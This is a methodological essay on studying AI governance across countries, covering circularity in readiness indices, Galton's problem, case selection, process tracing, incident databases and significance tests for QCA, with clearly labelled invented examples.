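The circularity is only partial in a Harvard student project. Mills, Mehrotra and Noorbakhsh (2025), in *Regulating Innovation*, took the technology pillar of the Oxford index as their outcome and items from its government pillar as explanatory variables. They estimated:

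technology = 18.2 + 0.126 × cybersecurity + 0.270 × regulatory quality + 0.087 × ethical principles − 0.259 × responsiveness

Under the heading "Responsive Governments Hinder Innovation", they take the last coefficient to mean that governments which adapt quickly to change limit technological progress.

The two pillars contain different items, so this result is not true by definition. However, the outcome influenced the explanatory variables through the way missing data were filled in. Mills and colleagues sorted countries by total readiness score and replaced missing values with those of similarly ranked countries. The technology pillar is part of that total, so a country's technology score helped determine which replacement values it received.

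The negative coefficient for responsiveness is also hard to interpret. Regulatory quality and responsiveness both reflect how well a government works, and when two explanatory variables overlap, a regression can easily give them opposite signs. In this equation, scoring ten points higher on both raises a country's technology score by only 0.1 points. The coefficient for responsiveness therefore describes governments that are unusually responsive for their level of regulatory quality, and there may be few of them. Responsiveness also does not measure regulation, since a government can respond to a new technology by funding it or by removing rules. Mills and colleagues' heading is incompatible with their concession that they cannot infer causality and with their finding that company investment in emerging technology was higher where governments were more responsive.

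Commentators can make the same mistake without a regression. CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* concludes that "governance matters more than technology alone", because countries with high scores tend to have clear strategies and accountability structures. But Oxford Insights includes policy and governance in the score, so the pattern isn't evidence that either helps a government use AI well.

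Index-makers can answer that they never presented the components as causes. Iida and colleagues call their framework normative, meaning that it covers what governments should consider in order to be ready for AI. On this view infrastructure is part of the definition of readiness, so it makes no sense to test whether it causes readiness. This is a good answer, but users must still check for themselves whether their explanatory variables overlap with the index's components. Mandon, who finds that a history of open trade predicts the IMF score, warns in a footnote that one of the index's components already includes trade openness.

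The overlap can be hard to see because many indices contain other indices. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses both the IMF and Oxford indices as inputs. Adeleke and colleagues' index includes two measures from Varieties of Democracy, a project that rates political systems. Under the published weights, these make up 4% of a country's score before any penalty. Anyone using the index to test whether democracies govern AI more responsibly should remove these measures first. In AGILE, Zeng and colleagues sometimes fill a gap in one indicator using the country's scores on related indicators, which accounts for some of the agreement among AGILE's indicators.

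### Documents and wealth

Critics also object that governments can earn points by publishing documents. Adeleke and colleagues give up to 22 points in each policy area: 16 for laws, strategies and other frameworks, and 6 for government initiatives. Up to 12 of the 16 depend on the type of document, while arrangements for carrying it out, such as a responsible body, a budget or monitoring, add at most one point. In AGILE, Zeng and colleagues give a country 100 points for having a national AI strategy and 0 for lacking one. All 40 countries in the index have one, so this indicator cannot explain any difference among them.

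Adeleke and colleagues reply that their index records whether governance measures exist and what they contain, not whether they work or how AI affects people. They have also tried to give implementation more weight in the 2026 edition. Their reply limits what a regression can show when it uses the index as its outcome. A researcher who finds that democracies score higher has learned that democracies have more governance measures, but would need other data to learn whether their citizens suffer less harm from AI.

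Zeng and colleagues also report a "generally positive correlation" between AGILE scores and GDP per head across the 40 countries. They give no coefficient, but their averages by income group show roughly how large it is.

| AGILE pillar | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI development level | 48 | 24 |
| Governance environment | 71 | 72 |
| Governance instruments | 58 | 38 |
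| Governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 |
| **Average of the four** | **55** | **45** |

The ten-point gap comes entirely from the development and instruments pillars. Part of it follows from the choice of indicators, since private investment and data centres count towards development. Middle-income countries do slightly better on "effectiveness", but that pillar covers public attitudes to AI, internet access, open models and research, not whether rules change what companies do.

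Zeng and colleagues answer that income is not decisive, since some poorer countries score well, some richer ones do not, and China scores highly on instruments despite relatively low general governance readiness. They could add that a correlation with wealth doesn't prove bias, because rich countries can afford more regulators and may govern AI better. Researchers still have to deal with the correlation, and adjusting for population does not remove it. In the per-person ranking of *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), Stanford's index of national AI activity, small rich countries such as Luxembourg do especially well.

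Mandon's search through 67 historical, political and economic variables suggests that the link between wealth and AI preparedness goes back decades. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 all help to predict a country's AI preparedness in 2023. Recent AI policies cannot have caused any of these, so if a regression leaves out long-run development, the estimated effect of a 2021 strategy may include advantages that the country already had sixty years earlier.

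### Galton's problem

An index can count the EU AI Act once for each member state. Zeng and colleagues treat a regional law as national wherever a country implements it, so the 14 EU members they list as enforcing the Act each qualify for 100 points on comprehensive AI legislation. South Korea received 50 because its own law was not yet in force. Treating the Act as national law makes sense for description, since it applies in Portugal just as a Portuguese law would, but a regression would count one piece of legislation as 14 separate successes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counts only the higher of a country's domestic and supranational scores. This prevents double credit within a country, but the same Act can still count once for every member.

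If ten neighbouring societies copy one custom, a researcher has closer to one piece of evidence than ten. Statisticians call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton. In 1888, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented correlations among the customs of several hundred societies, Galton asked how many of those societies had copied their customs from a common source.

In an invented example, a researcher asks whether countries with a strong data protection authority are more likely to have an AI law. Her sample of 60 countries includes all 27 EU members, each of which has both the authority and the law.

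| Sample | AI law among countries with a strong authority | AI law among countries without one |
|---|---|---|
| 33 countries outside the EU | 5 of 15 (33%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| All 60 countries | 32 of 42 (76%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| 33 countries, plus the EU as one case | 6 of 16 (38%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |

There is no association outside the EU. Among all 60 countries, the gap is 43 percentage points. If the countries were independent, as a standard test assumes, an association this strong would arise by chance in only about two of every thousand samples. When the EU's single legislature is counted once instead of 27 times, the gap shrinks to four points.

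How far EU member states count as separate cases depends on the question. They provide 27 observations of how national authorities enforce the AI Act, but close to one observation of why a legislature adopted it. A study of the Act's effects on innovation could use patent figures from 27 countries, but the change in the law would be the same in all of them.

The problem extends beyond formal unions, because countries also resemble their neighbours and those with which they share a language or history. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) found that researchers in economics and psychology rarely control for such links. It reanalysed twelve published cross-national correlations, and half became compatible with no association once it controlled for geographic and linguistic closeness. The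 correlations did not concern AI regulation, so the same proportion may not apply there, but there is good reason to expect the same kind of error because governments borrow one another's AI laws.

Claessens and colleagues also simulated data with links between countries and found that the usual controls left too many false positives. They recommended Bayesian models that include the links directly. Wolfer and Koplenig, in *Leakage explains the apparent superiority of Bayesian random effect models*, object that those models did well because they had information about how the data were simulated. In *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, Claessens and colleagues reply that the usual controls perform poorly whether or not a better alternative exists. They seem right about that, but their reply doesn't settle which method to use instead. A researcher rarely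 knows how a policy spread, and a control for region can also remove a real effect. If strong data protection authorities do lead to AI laws, and both are concentrated in Europe, controlling for region will discard much of the evidence for that effect.

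## The case for comparing a few countries or incidents closely

China and the United Kingdom both require certain organisations to enter their algorithms in an official register. An index that gave a point for having a mandatory register would score the two countries equally. For *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) read the rules, guidance and published entries, and found that the two registers have little in common. In China, a company needs the regulator's acceptance before it can offer the public a chatbot. In the UK, a government department describes its own software online, and no regulator checks the description.

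Close comparison is good at finding differences between countries or incidents, because a researcher with only a few cases has time to read nearly everything about them. Whether it can also establish causes depends mostly on how she picks the cases.

### Mill's methods and matched cases

In his *System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described two methods that comparative researchers still use. With the *method of difference*, a researcher compares a case that has the outcome with one that lacks it and looks for the one way they differ. With the *method of agreement*, the researcher compares cases that share the outcome and looks for the one thing they have in common. MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates both with an example about students who fall ill after lunch. If two students ate the same meal, except that one also had coleslaw, and only that student fell ill, the method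 of difference points to the coleslaw. If four ill students ate lunches that had only coleslaw in common, the method of agreement also points to the coleslaw.

Political scientists have turned these methods into research designs. In a *most-similar* design, the cases are alike in every relevant way except the condition being studied. For example, a researcher might compare how quickly developers repair faults in two countries with similar wealth, courts and AI industries, only one of which requires developers to report serious incidents. In a *most-different* design, the cases share the condition and the outcome but little else. This design is weaker because a researcher who looks only at countries with the reporting requirement can't see what happens without it.

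Comparisons of a few cases can be trustworthy if they provide a good substitute for the counterfactual. *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research* (Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer, 2019) points out that one perfectly matched case would be enough. More cases help because perfect matches are rare and chance affects every outcome.

They tested two-case comparisons on simulated data, where they knew the true effect. Each case had a condition *x*, a confounder *z* and some random noise *e*, and its outcome was *y* = *x* + *z* + *e*, so the true effect of *x* was 1. They picked two cases by a fixed rule and calculated the effect as (*y*₁ − *y*₂)/(*x*₁ − *x*₂). Substituting for *y* shows where this estimate goes wrong:

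estimate = 1 + (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

The two fractions are the error in the estimate. A close match on *z* removes the first, and a large gap in *x* shrinks both. If the noise in the two cases differs by 1.5, the estimate is off by 3 when their *x* values are 0.5 apart and by 0.3 when they are 5 apart.

Plümper and colleagues picked the pair of cases with a large gap in *x* and a small gap in *z*. This gave a typical error of 0.36 when they chose from 100 cases and 0.52 when they chose from 20. Random pairs gave typical errors of about 17 and 9, respectively.

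These results favour close comparison, but the best rule works only if the researcher can identify and measure the confounder. Its error also doubled when *x* and *z* were strongly correlated, because few cases then had a high *x* without a high *z*. Comparisons of AI laws often have this problem, since EU members share the AI Act and much else. Many researchers don't follow a rule. Gisselquist observes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that scholars commonly admit to choosing their cases for practical reasons and constructing the comparison afterwards.

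### Process tracing

Even well-matched countries differ in many ways, and *process tracing* can help a researcher decide which difference mattered. She works out what evidence she should find if her explanation is true, then looks for it in drafts, minutes and interviews. Evidence supports her explanation more strongly when it would be unlikely to exist if the explanation were false.

Suppose a researcher suspects that Vietnam's drafters took their requirement of human control over AI from the EU's AI Act, and she starts by giving this even odds. The example below uses invented probabilities to show how two pieces of evidence would change those odds.

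| Evidence | Probability if the story is true | Probability if it is false | Odds if she finds it | Odds if she searches and does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry had a translation of the EU act before drafting | 95% | 60% | 1.6 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
| A marginal note in a draft cites the EU article | 20% | 1% | 20 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |

To test whether Vietnam copied a clause from the EU, a researcher can check whether the ministry had a translation of the EU text. Methodologists call this a *hoop test*. Having no translation would rule out the copying explanation, but having one proves little, since a ministry might own a translation without copying from it. A drafter's marginal note citing the EU clause would be a *smoking gun*. Finding one would nearly settle the matter, but its absence means little because few drafters write such notes. Copying can also be ruled out if the Vietnamese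 clause came before the EU's.

A researcher can do all of this with a single country. However, officials also write memos to justify decisions they have already made, and a researcher who looks only for evidence of the explanation she favours will probably find some.

### Algorithm registers in China and the UK

Pi and colleagues use documents to describe two institutions, and a score would not show much of what they found. By November 2025, China's register had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations. A company that doesn't register may be unable to launch its service or may have to withdraw it. It also risks fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible. Some app stores require a registration number. Companies must report changes within ten working days, but the public sees only short summaries, which the regulator releases in batches as Word documents.

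The UK's public-sector register had fewer than ten entries in 2022, when it was voluntary, and about eighty by 2025, after the government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. This suggests that the mandate mattered, although departments were probably also using more AI by then. Anyone can search the full entries, but a department that fails to register faces no penalty.

In 2022, two police forces registered a tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse and promised to assess its impact before deploying it. By 2025 the entry still had no impact assessment, and Pi and colleagues learned only from other sources that the project was on hold. The case illustrates how a register can become outdated without enforcement, but it is weak evidence about central departments under the mandate, because local police made the entry when registration was voluntary.

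Details like these should also change how a statistician uses the data. Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, so a city's registrations may reflect its subsidies as well as its AI industry. The number of entries is also a poor measure of a company's importance. Tencent had 33, while DeepSeek, whose model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, had two.

Pi and colleagues say that they did not assess whether either register works, and that they could not observe how Chinese officials check submissions. They chose the two countries because both have mandatory and fairly mature registers, and they count their own institutional ties to both as an advantage. The choice suits a description but would not support a causal claim, because China's register covers companies and the other covers government bodies. China's register may be stricter because of its political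 system, or because governments everywhere police companies more strictly than they police themselves.

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, are similarly explicit about the limits of their sample of seven countries and the EU. They assess each one's whole collection of laws, strategies, institutions and voluntary guidance, rather than just its best-known law. They record a cut-off date and link every score to the provision that supports it. They report computing power and national wealth separately, so a country doesn't score higher on policy merely because it is rich.

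They selected the eight for variety and write that the set "cannot establish global prevalence". If six of the eight relied mainly on voluntary guidance, that would not show that three-quarters of all governments do. They also score policies only on what they provide on paper. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, which relies on guidance and public disclosure instead of penalties for companies, might change conduct more or less than its text suggests.

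### Choosing cases by their outcome

Studying only the countries that succeeded can mislead researchers about why they did, as Geddes (1990) showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments restrained trade unions, and many concluded that restraining unions contributes to growth. Geddes tested this by scoring developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and comparing the scores with their growth between 1960 and 1982.

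In East Asia, repression of unions accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Governments in slow-growing countries had restrained unions just as often, but specialists on East Asia had not studied those countries. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, against 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region had much the same effect as deliberately choosing fast growers.

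*A Comparative Study of Artificial Intelligence Governance Patterns in Selected Countries* repeats the mistake with AI policies. Researchers at Imam Hossein University in Tehran looked for lessons for Iran by selecting countries with readiness scores above 70: the United States, China, the EU, the UK, Japan and Singapore. They made an exception for Iran, which scored 65. They recommend that Iran combine the EU's risk-based approach with Singapore's institutional coordination. But other countries may have tried the same policies and remained unready, and the selection rule would have excluded them.

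The Tehran researchers also chose cases to represent state-centred, market-driven and rights-based models of governance, then reported these same three models as the dominant patterns they found. They called the design "most similar", although they deliberately mixed democratic and authoritarian systems.

Adding a failure for contrast is not enough if the researcher still chooses cases by outcome. When Plümper and colleagues picked the pair with the largest gap in outcomes, the typical error was about 13. Even adding the outcome to their best simple rule raised the error from 0.36 to 1.56. Extreme outcomes are often partly due to luck, so a researcher who looks for them tends to select lucky and unlucky countries.

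Geddes grants that studies of successes are useful for discovering possible causes, and says only that they cannot test them. In a more debatable example, she tested the sociologist Theda Skocpol's argument, based mainly on France, Russia and China, that foreign military threats help cause revolutions. She examined nine Latin American countries with the social structure that Skocpol's theory required. Of eight serious military defeats, only one, in Bolivia, was followed by a revolution within twenty years. Two other revolutions, in Mexico and Nicaragua, happened without a preceding defeat.

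Sekhon replies in *Quality Meets Quantity* that these cases refute Skocpol only if threats must always lead to revolution. If threats merely make revolution more likely, Geddes's data support Skocpol. By a rough calculation, one of the eight defeats (13%) led to a revolution, compared with two of the nine countries' roughly 60 other twenty-year periods since independence (3%). But the higher rate after defeats depends entirely on Bolivia, so this support is weak.

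### When several causes are at work

In *Small N's and big conclusions* (1991), Lieberson identifies four assumptions behind using Mill's methods on a few cases: causes always produce their effects, measurements contain no errors, the outcome has only one cause, and causes do not interact. He considers these assumptions wrong for most social processes. An invented example, in which the outcome is whether AI developers report incidents to the government, shows what happens when the last two are false.

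| Country | Legal duty to report | Funded inspectorate | Industry reporting scheme | Developers report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garmond | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hestia | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ilvania | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jorland | No | No | No | No |
| Kestria | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A researcher who compares Garmond with Hestia finds that the legal duty has a decisive effect. Her colleague compares Ilvania with Jorland and finds no effect. Both are right about the countries they studied, because the duty works only where inspectors enforce it. But if the first researcher advises a government without inspectors to copy Garmond's law, the law won't work there.

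The method of agreement does worse here. Developers report in both Garmond and Kestria, but the two countries share none of the three conditions. The method therefore eliminates all three, although each contributes to reporting in one country or the other.

Omitted conditions cause similar trouble. If nobody had recorded which countries fund an inspectorate, Garmond and Ilvania would look identical, and the recorded conditions could not explain their different outcomes. Process tracing helps here more than additional scores would, because a researcher who asks Garmond's developers why they report will probably hear about the inspectors, even if she had never thought to include them.

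### Sorting countries by their strategies

Commentators often sort countries into an American, a European and a Chinese model of AI governance. Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, tested this scheme on the latest national AI strategies of 56 countries. They scored each strategy on eight themes, such as ethics, growth and public services, and grouped countries with similar profiles. The four resulting groups did not match the three models. One includes France, Germany, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. Another includes the United States, Britain, Brazil and Sweden, and a third includes China, India, Japan and Estonia.

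This is good evidence that the three models describe strategy documents badly. It also conflicts with the grouping by the Tehran researchers, who placed the UK with the EU rather than the United States. Both groupings might be defensible, because Antoine and Chalmers compared the themes of single documents, while the Tehran researchers also considered regulation and infrastructure.

The choice of document can also change a country's position. Antoine and Chalmers used the American AI Action Plan of 2025, and they note that the government's shorter, more targeted legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the United States elsewhere on their map. They regard this as part of their point, because governments write policy texts for particular purposes at particular moments. That answer is reasonable if the aim is to describe texts. But anyone who uses the groups as a condition in a regression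 or a QCA would be treating a feature of one document as a lasting feature of the country.

Antoine and Chalmers also argue that reading the strategies is a more reliable basis for cross-country analysis than the three models, and that the models mislead anyone trying to anticipate regulation. They do not test whether their own groups predict later rules, and there is reason to doubt it, because Germany, Sweden and Finland are in three different groups although the same AI Act applies in all of them. Prabhakar and colleagues avoid this error by counting binding law alongside strategies, and they give a cut-off date so that readers know which texts they included.

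### Learning from incidents

The AI Incident Database collects public reports, mostly from the news, of alleged harms and near-harms involving AI. Researchers can study one of these incidents as closely as they would a country. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes Carl Macrae's 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, from technology to organisational culture. He could do so because transport investigators had published detailed reports, which most AI incidents lack.

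Richards and colleagues traced what followed when fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school in 2023. Parents organised and demanded action from the school, and the police opened an investigation but recovered no images. One pupil and her mother lobbied in Washington. State lawmakers then promised new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. This sequence makes it plausible that the incident hastened legislation, but it did not give rise to the federal bill, which had been introduced before.

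They also analysed all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. Members of the public going about ordinary civic life were among those harmed in 39% of incidents, and users of the system in 35%. In about 45%, the same organisation had developed and deployed the system. In 9.4%, both the developer and the deployer were unknown, and most of these incidents involved deepfakes.

Editors had tagged responses to 48 incidents. Based on the published percentages, about 4% of incidents where one known organisation was both developer and deployer drew a response, compared with about 15% of those where both were unknown. Richards and colleagues conclude that a known responsible party does not make a response more likely. But an unknown developer cannot respond, and the responses in that group came from victims, lawmakers and others. Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements of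 the kind the editors had set out to collect. The figures are therefore better evidence that anonymous deepfakes provoke public reaction than that known companies are reluctant to respond.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used the same database to identify six mechanisms by which AI causes harm, and concluded that no single approach to prevention will cover them all. Incident reports are good evidence for this because one genuine example of each mechanism is enough. CSET also concluded that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities", since many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. Examples alone can't establish this, because simple systems may appear often due to how many are in use, even if each is fairly safe. The incidents do support the narrower conclusion that rules covering only the most capable models would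 miss some real harms.

News coverage is also selective. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that journalists favour surprising and controversial events, that nearly all the reports are in English, and that a handful of people submit hundreds of them. They suspect that the focus on police use of AI, with seven incidents involving the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, partly reflects a few editors' interests.

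The number of incidents in a database depends on how its editors count them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one incident per family. The same problem arises when a chatbot makes the same error for thousands of users.

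The number of entries is the product of three quantities:

entries = systems in use × harmful incidents per system × share of incidents recorded

Suppose a country has 20 entries in the year before a new safety rule and 60 in the year after. Two hypothetical histories fit these figures equally well.

| | Before the rule | After: safer systems | After: more dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
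| Harmful incidents | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Incidents per 100 systems | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Share recorded | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| **Entries in the database** | **20** | **60** | **60** |

We can't tell from incident entries alone whether the rate of harm has halved or doubled. CSET suggests that the recent surge in incidents may mean that current approaches to prevention are falling short, but incidents could also surge if AI systems became safer and were used much more widely.

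Researchers could tell these two histories apart if they knew both the number of deployments and the share of incidents recorded. The rule itself can change that share. If the law makes developers report serious incidents, as the EU's AI Act does, more incidents may become public, and a rule that prevents harm could appear to increase it. Entries can also fall without any improvement in safety. If journalists lose interest and the recorded share drops from 20% to 10%, the same 100 incidents produce 10 entries instead of 20. Even an accurately measured fall in the rate of harm would not show that the rule worked, because developers might have made their systems safer without it.

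## Can a pattern in a few cases be told from chance?

Even with accurate data, a researcher who compares a few countries can find a perfect pattern by chance. Suppose she sorts eight countries by three conditions, and four of them have an AI law. The countries fill five truth-table rows, three with two countries each and two with one country each. In every row, the countries either all have a law or all lack one, so no row is contradictory.

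There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight countries have a law. A pair avoids contradiction only if both countries have a law or neither does. The four countries with laws must therefore be either two of the three pairs (three ways) or one pair and both single countries (three ways). That is 6 ways out of 70, so the researcher had an 8.6% chance of a perfect fit even if the conditions have nothing to do with AI laws.

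Now suppose she has data on ten conditions and can use any three, which gives 120 possible models. If all of them filled their rows in the same way, about ten (120 × 0.086) would fit perfectly by chance. A reader who sees only the published model can't tell whether she tried the other 119.

### Simulations with known causes

Nobody knows for certain why real countries adopt laws, so real data can't show how often QCA gets the answer right. Critics have therefore tested it on invented data with known causes. Lucas and Szatrowski (2014), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective*, reported that QCA found the correct causal explanation in only 3 of 70 solutions. They concluded that researchers should reject the method.

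That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Rohlfing refers to "the notorious mistake in their first simulation". In *Why simulations are appropriate for evaluating Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Rohlfing, 2015), he adds that a single invented data set may happen to suit a method or not, so measuring the method's general performance requires a large number of them. Rohlfing and Schneider (2014) complain more broadly that some critics misrepresent how QCA works and that others blame its principles for researchers' mistakes in applying it.

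In *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*, a second group of critics (Krogslund, Choi and Poertner) added a condition made of random numbers to three published studies and reran QCA thousands of times. The random condition appeared in the solution in 75% of runs for a study of South Korean welfare spending, 99% for one of trade reform in Latin America, and 100% for one of foreign policy preferences in 15 EU states.

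Rohlfing objects that Krogslund and colleagues drew their consistency thresholds from the whole range between 0 and 1, although researchers rarely go below 0.75. He was criticizing another part of their paper, but the objection applies here too. The wide range could explain the Korean figure, because the quarter of runs without the random condition may include most of those with a sensible threshold, but it can't explain the EU figure, because there the random condition appeared whatever the threshold.

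The EU result arises because adding a random condition to the other four spreads 15 states over 32 rows. Most occupied rows then have no occupied neighbour that differs only in the random condition, so QCA can't merge them and the random condition stays in the formula. Its presence means that the data could not rule it out, which is much weaker than evidence that it matters. Readers who treat every condition in a published formula as a cause will often be wrong.

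Hug's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* examines how much a result can depend on one or two countries. In its data on 16 rich countries, a strong welfare state went with strong unions and a corporatist industrial system, plus either a strong left party or a homogeneous society. Removing one country changed this formula in 2 of 16 runs, and removing two changed it in 29 of 120. The result depended on Ireland and Belgium because each fit only one of the formula's two combinations of conditions, while every other country that fit one also fit the other.

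Miscoding did more damage. When Hug reversed the outcome for one country, the formula changed in 4 of 16 runs. When he reversed two, just under 40% of runs kept the original formula according to his text, but only 17.5% did according to his table. The table lists 37.5% for a different formula, so he probably took the figure in the text from the wrong line. By either figure, most runs gave a wrong answer after two errors in 16 countries.

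Defenders of QCA reasonably replied to some of these simulations that a solution can be incomplete without being false. If a law has three causes and QCA finds one of them, the researcher has still learned something true. Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, therefore counted a claim as false only if it contradicted the known causes. With 20 correct cases, about 30% of QCA's claims were false when there was one additional miscoded case, and about 60% when there were three. The double bind of the title is that more cases help to reveal all the causes but also give researchers more chances to make a coding error.

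Errors of this size are plausible in AI policy research, where Stanford HAI's change of counting method alone would have moved Russia across many crossover points.

### How many conditions a study can afford

Some QCA methodologists replied that the method can tell real data from random data if researchers limit the number of conditions. With few conditions, several countries share each row of the truth table, and random outcomes will usually produce contradictions, so a table without them is informative. With many conditions, most countries have a row to themselves, so even random outcomes would produce few contradictions.

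The table below gives the chance that random data produce no contradictory row, assuming that each country is equally likely to fall in any row and that a coin toss decides its outcome.

| Number of countries | 3 conditions (8 rows) | 5 conditions (32 rows) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18% | 64% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 16% |

Doubling the number of countries makes a perfect fit with three conditions very unlikely to be due to chance, but adding two conditions undoes most of that gain. Marx and Dusa's 2011 benchmark tables show how many conditions researchers can use with a given number of cases.

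In *A Phantom Menace*, Mkrtchyan and Thiem reject the benchmarks. They argue that any data set produced by real causes could also have been produced by a purely random process, so no ratio of conditions to cases can show which one produced it. They conclude that researchers need not worry about random data.

Their premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row, just as a two-headed coin would. We would still suspect the coin, because a fair one does this about once in a million attempts. How strongly a pattern counts against chance depends on how often chance would produce it, and the table shows that this varies enormously with the number of conditions.

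Mkrtchyan and Thiem also argue, more convincingly, that the benchmarks force QCA into causal errors. A researcher who drops real causes to satisfy a benchmark guards against overfitting at the risk of confounding, and with eight countries she can't avoid both.

### Reshuffling the outcomes

Instead of relying on a general benchmark, researchers can calculate how often chance would match their own result. Braumoeller (2015), in *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, adapted the permutation test for this purpose. It has four steps:

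1. Calculate the consistency of a combination in the real data.
2. Keep each country's conditions as they are, but shuffle the outcome scores among the countries, and calculate consistency again.
3. Repeat this many times. The share of shuffles with a consistency at least as high as the real one is the *p-value*. A common convention treats results below 5% as unlikely to be chance.
4. Correct for the number of combinations tested, since one of twenty useless combinations will pass a 5% test on average.

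The invented example of Arland and its five neighbours is small enough to check every possible shuffle of the outcome scores. The first route to a strict AI law, a strong data protection authority together with close EU trade ties, had a consistency of 0.92. The six scores can be arranged in 720 ways, and 104 of those arrangements give a consistency of 0.92 or more, so the p-value is 14%.

Delmia's route, a scandal without an authority or trade ties, had a slightly higher consistency of 0.93. Of the 720 arrangements, 312 produce a consistency at least that high, for a p-value of 43%. Delmia is the only country with a high membership in this route, so almost any arrangement that gives Delmia a high outcome score reaches that level. Readers therefore can't judge how surprising a result is from its consistency alone.

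Correcting for multiple tests makes a pattern even harder to tell from chance. A software version of the test, drhutools' *fsQCApermTest*, uses 10,000 shuffles by default and applies Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of combinations tested. With five occupied rows, this raises a p-value of 14% to 72%. Real studies can have the same problem. Braumoeller re-examined a study of why protest movements succeeded in the Arab Spring and found that even very strong QCA results could plausibly be due to chance.

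### Running QCA on random data

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson also suggested running QCA on random data to see whether it returns a result. Gibson and Vann (2018), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, turned this into a test. They generate 2,000 random data sets with the same number of cases and conditions as the real study, and with each condition and the outcome as common as in that study. They run QCA on each data set with the researcher's thresholds and record how often it returns any combination.

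In an initial 2.5 million runs with 10 to 60 cases, raising the frequency threshold protected best against spurious results. Each additional case required per row cut the odds of a spurious result by about half. A higher consistency threshold also helped on average, but much less when most cases had the outcome anyway. If 90% of countries have an AI strategy, almost any group of them will show high consistency for that outcome.

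Surprisingly, each additional case raised the odds of a spurious result by about 3% when the other settings stayed the same. Extra cases fill extra rows, and each row that meets the frequency threshold is another opportunity for a match to arise by chance.

Gibson and Vann then applied the test to rallies by the Tea Party, an American conservative movement, in Florida's 67 counties. They used five conditions, a consistency threshold of 0.85 and a frequency threshold of one. QCA found three combinations, all with perfect consistency, but it also returned a result for 94% of the random data sets. When they required three cases per row and a consistency of 0.9, one combination remained and the share of random data sets with a result fell to 6%. They call this result significant at the 1% level, although 6% is too high even for the usual 5% level.

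The 94% is the chance that QCA would find some pattern, however weak, in random data. Nineteen of the 67 counties had a rally, and the published coverage figures imply that the three combinations covered seven, two and one counties. A single county has a 28% chance of having had a rally, so the last combination is no evidence of a pattern. But seven counties picked at random would all have had rallies only about once in 17,000 attempts. Five conditions allow 242 combinations, and multiplying by 242 to account for all of them gives 1.4%. The largest combination was therefore probably not an accident, even though the analysis as a whole failed the test.

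Researchers should ideally report both tests, because Gibson and Vann's shows whether the settings are too permissive and Braumoeller's shows which combinations are stronger than chance would normally produce.

### Real patterns that a test can miss

With few cases, a real pattern can also fail a permutation test. A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real pattern. Rohlfing (2018), in *Power and False Negatives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, estimates it by simulation. The researcher chooses the consistency she believes the combination truly has and a lower value to rule out. The computer generates many data sets with that assumed consistency, applies a permutation test to each, and counts how often the test rules out the lower value.

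A guide to the qcapower software gives examples for a combination whose true consistency is perfect. With 15 cases, a researcher would be able to rule out a consistency of 0.85 only about half the time. To rule out 0.80 with 90% power, she would need 33 cases. Assuming perfect consistency is favourable, since few combinations in politics work without exception.

Rohlfing also estimated the power of 63 published truth-table analyses. Even under the most favourable assumptions, about half had low power. A low-powered study may wrongly leave a row out of the formula, which makes the simplified formula wrong too. So when a study of 15 countries finds that a condition plays no part in the adoption of AI laws, that is weak evidence that the condition is irrelevant.

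### Does chance matter if QCA only describes?

Many defenders of QCA think these tests are irrelevant to the method's purpose. Rubinson and Ragin present QCA as a way to formalise the comparisons that qualitative researchers already make, and a formal description of eight countries can be correct whatever the p-value. If the four countries with AI laws all had strong authorities, reshuffling the data doesn't change that fact. Researchers also often study every relevant case, so they aren't using a sample to infer anything about a wider population. Ragin and others also reject simulations because invented cases have no history, whereas a researcher studying real cases would know enough about them to discard an irrelevant condition.

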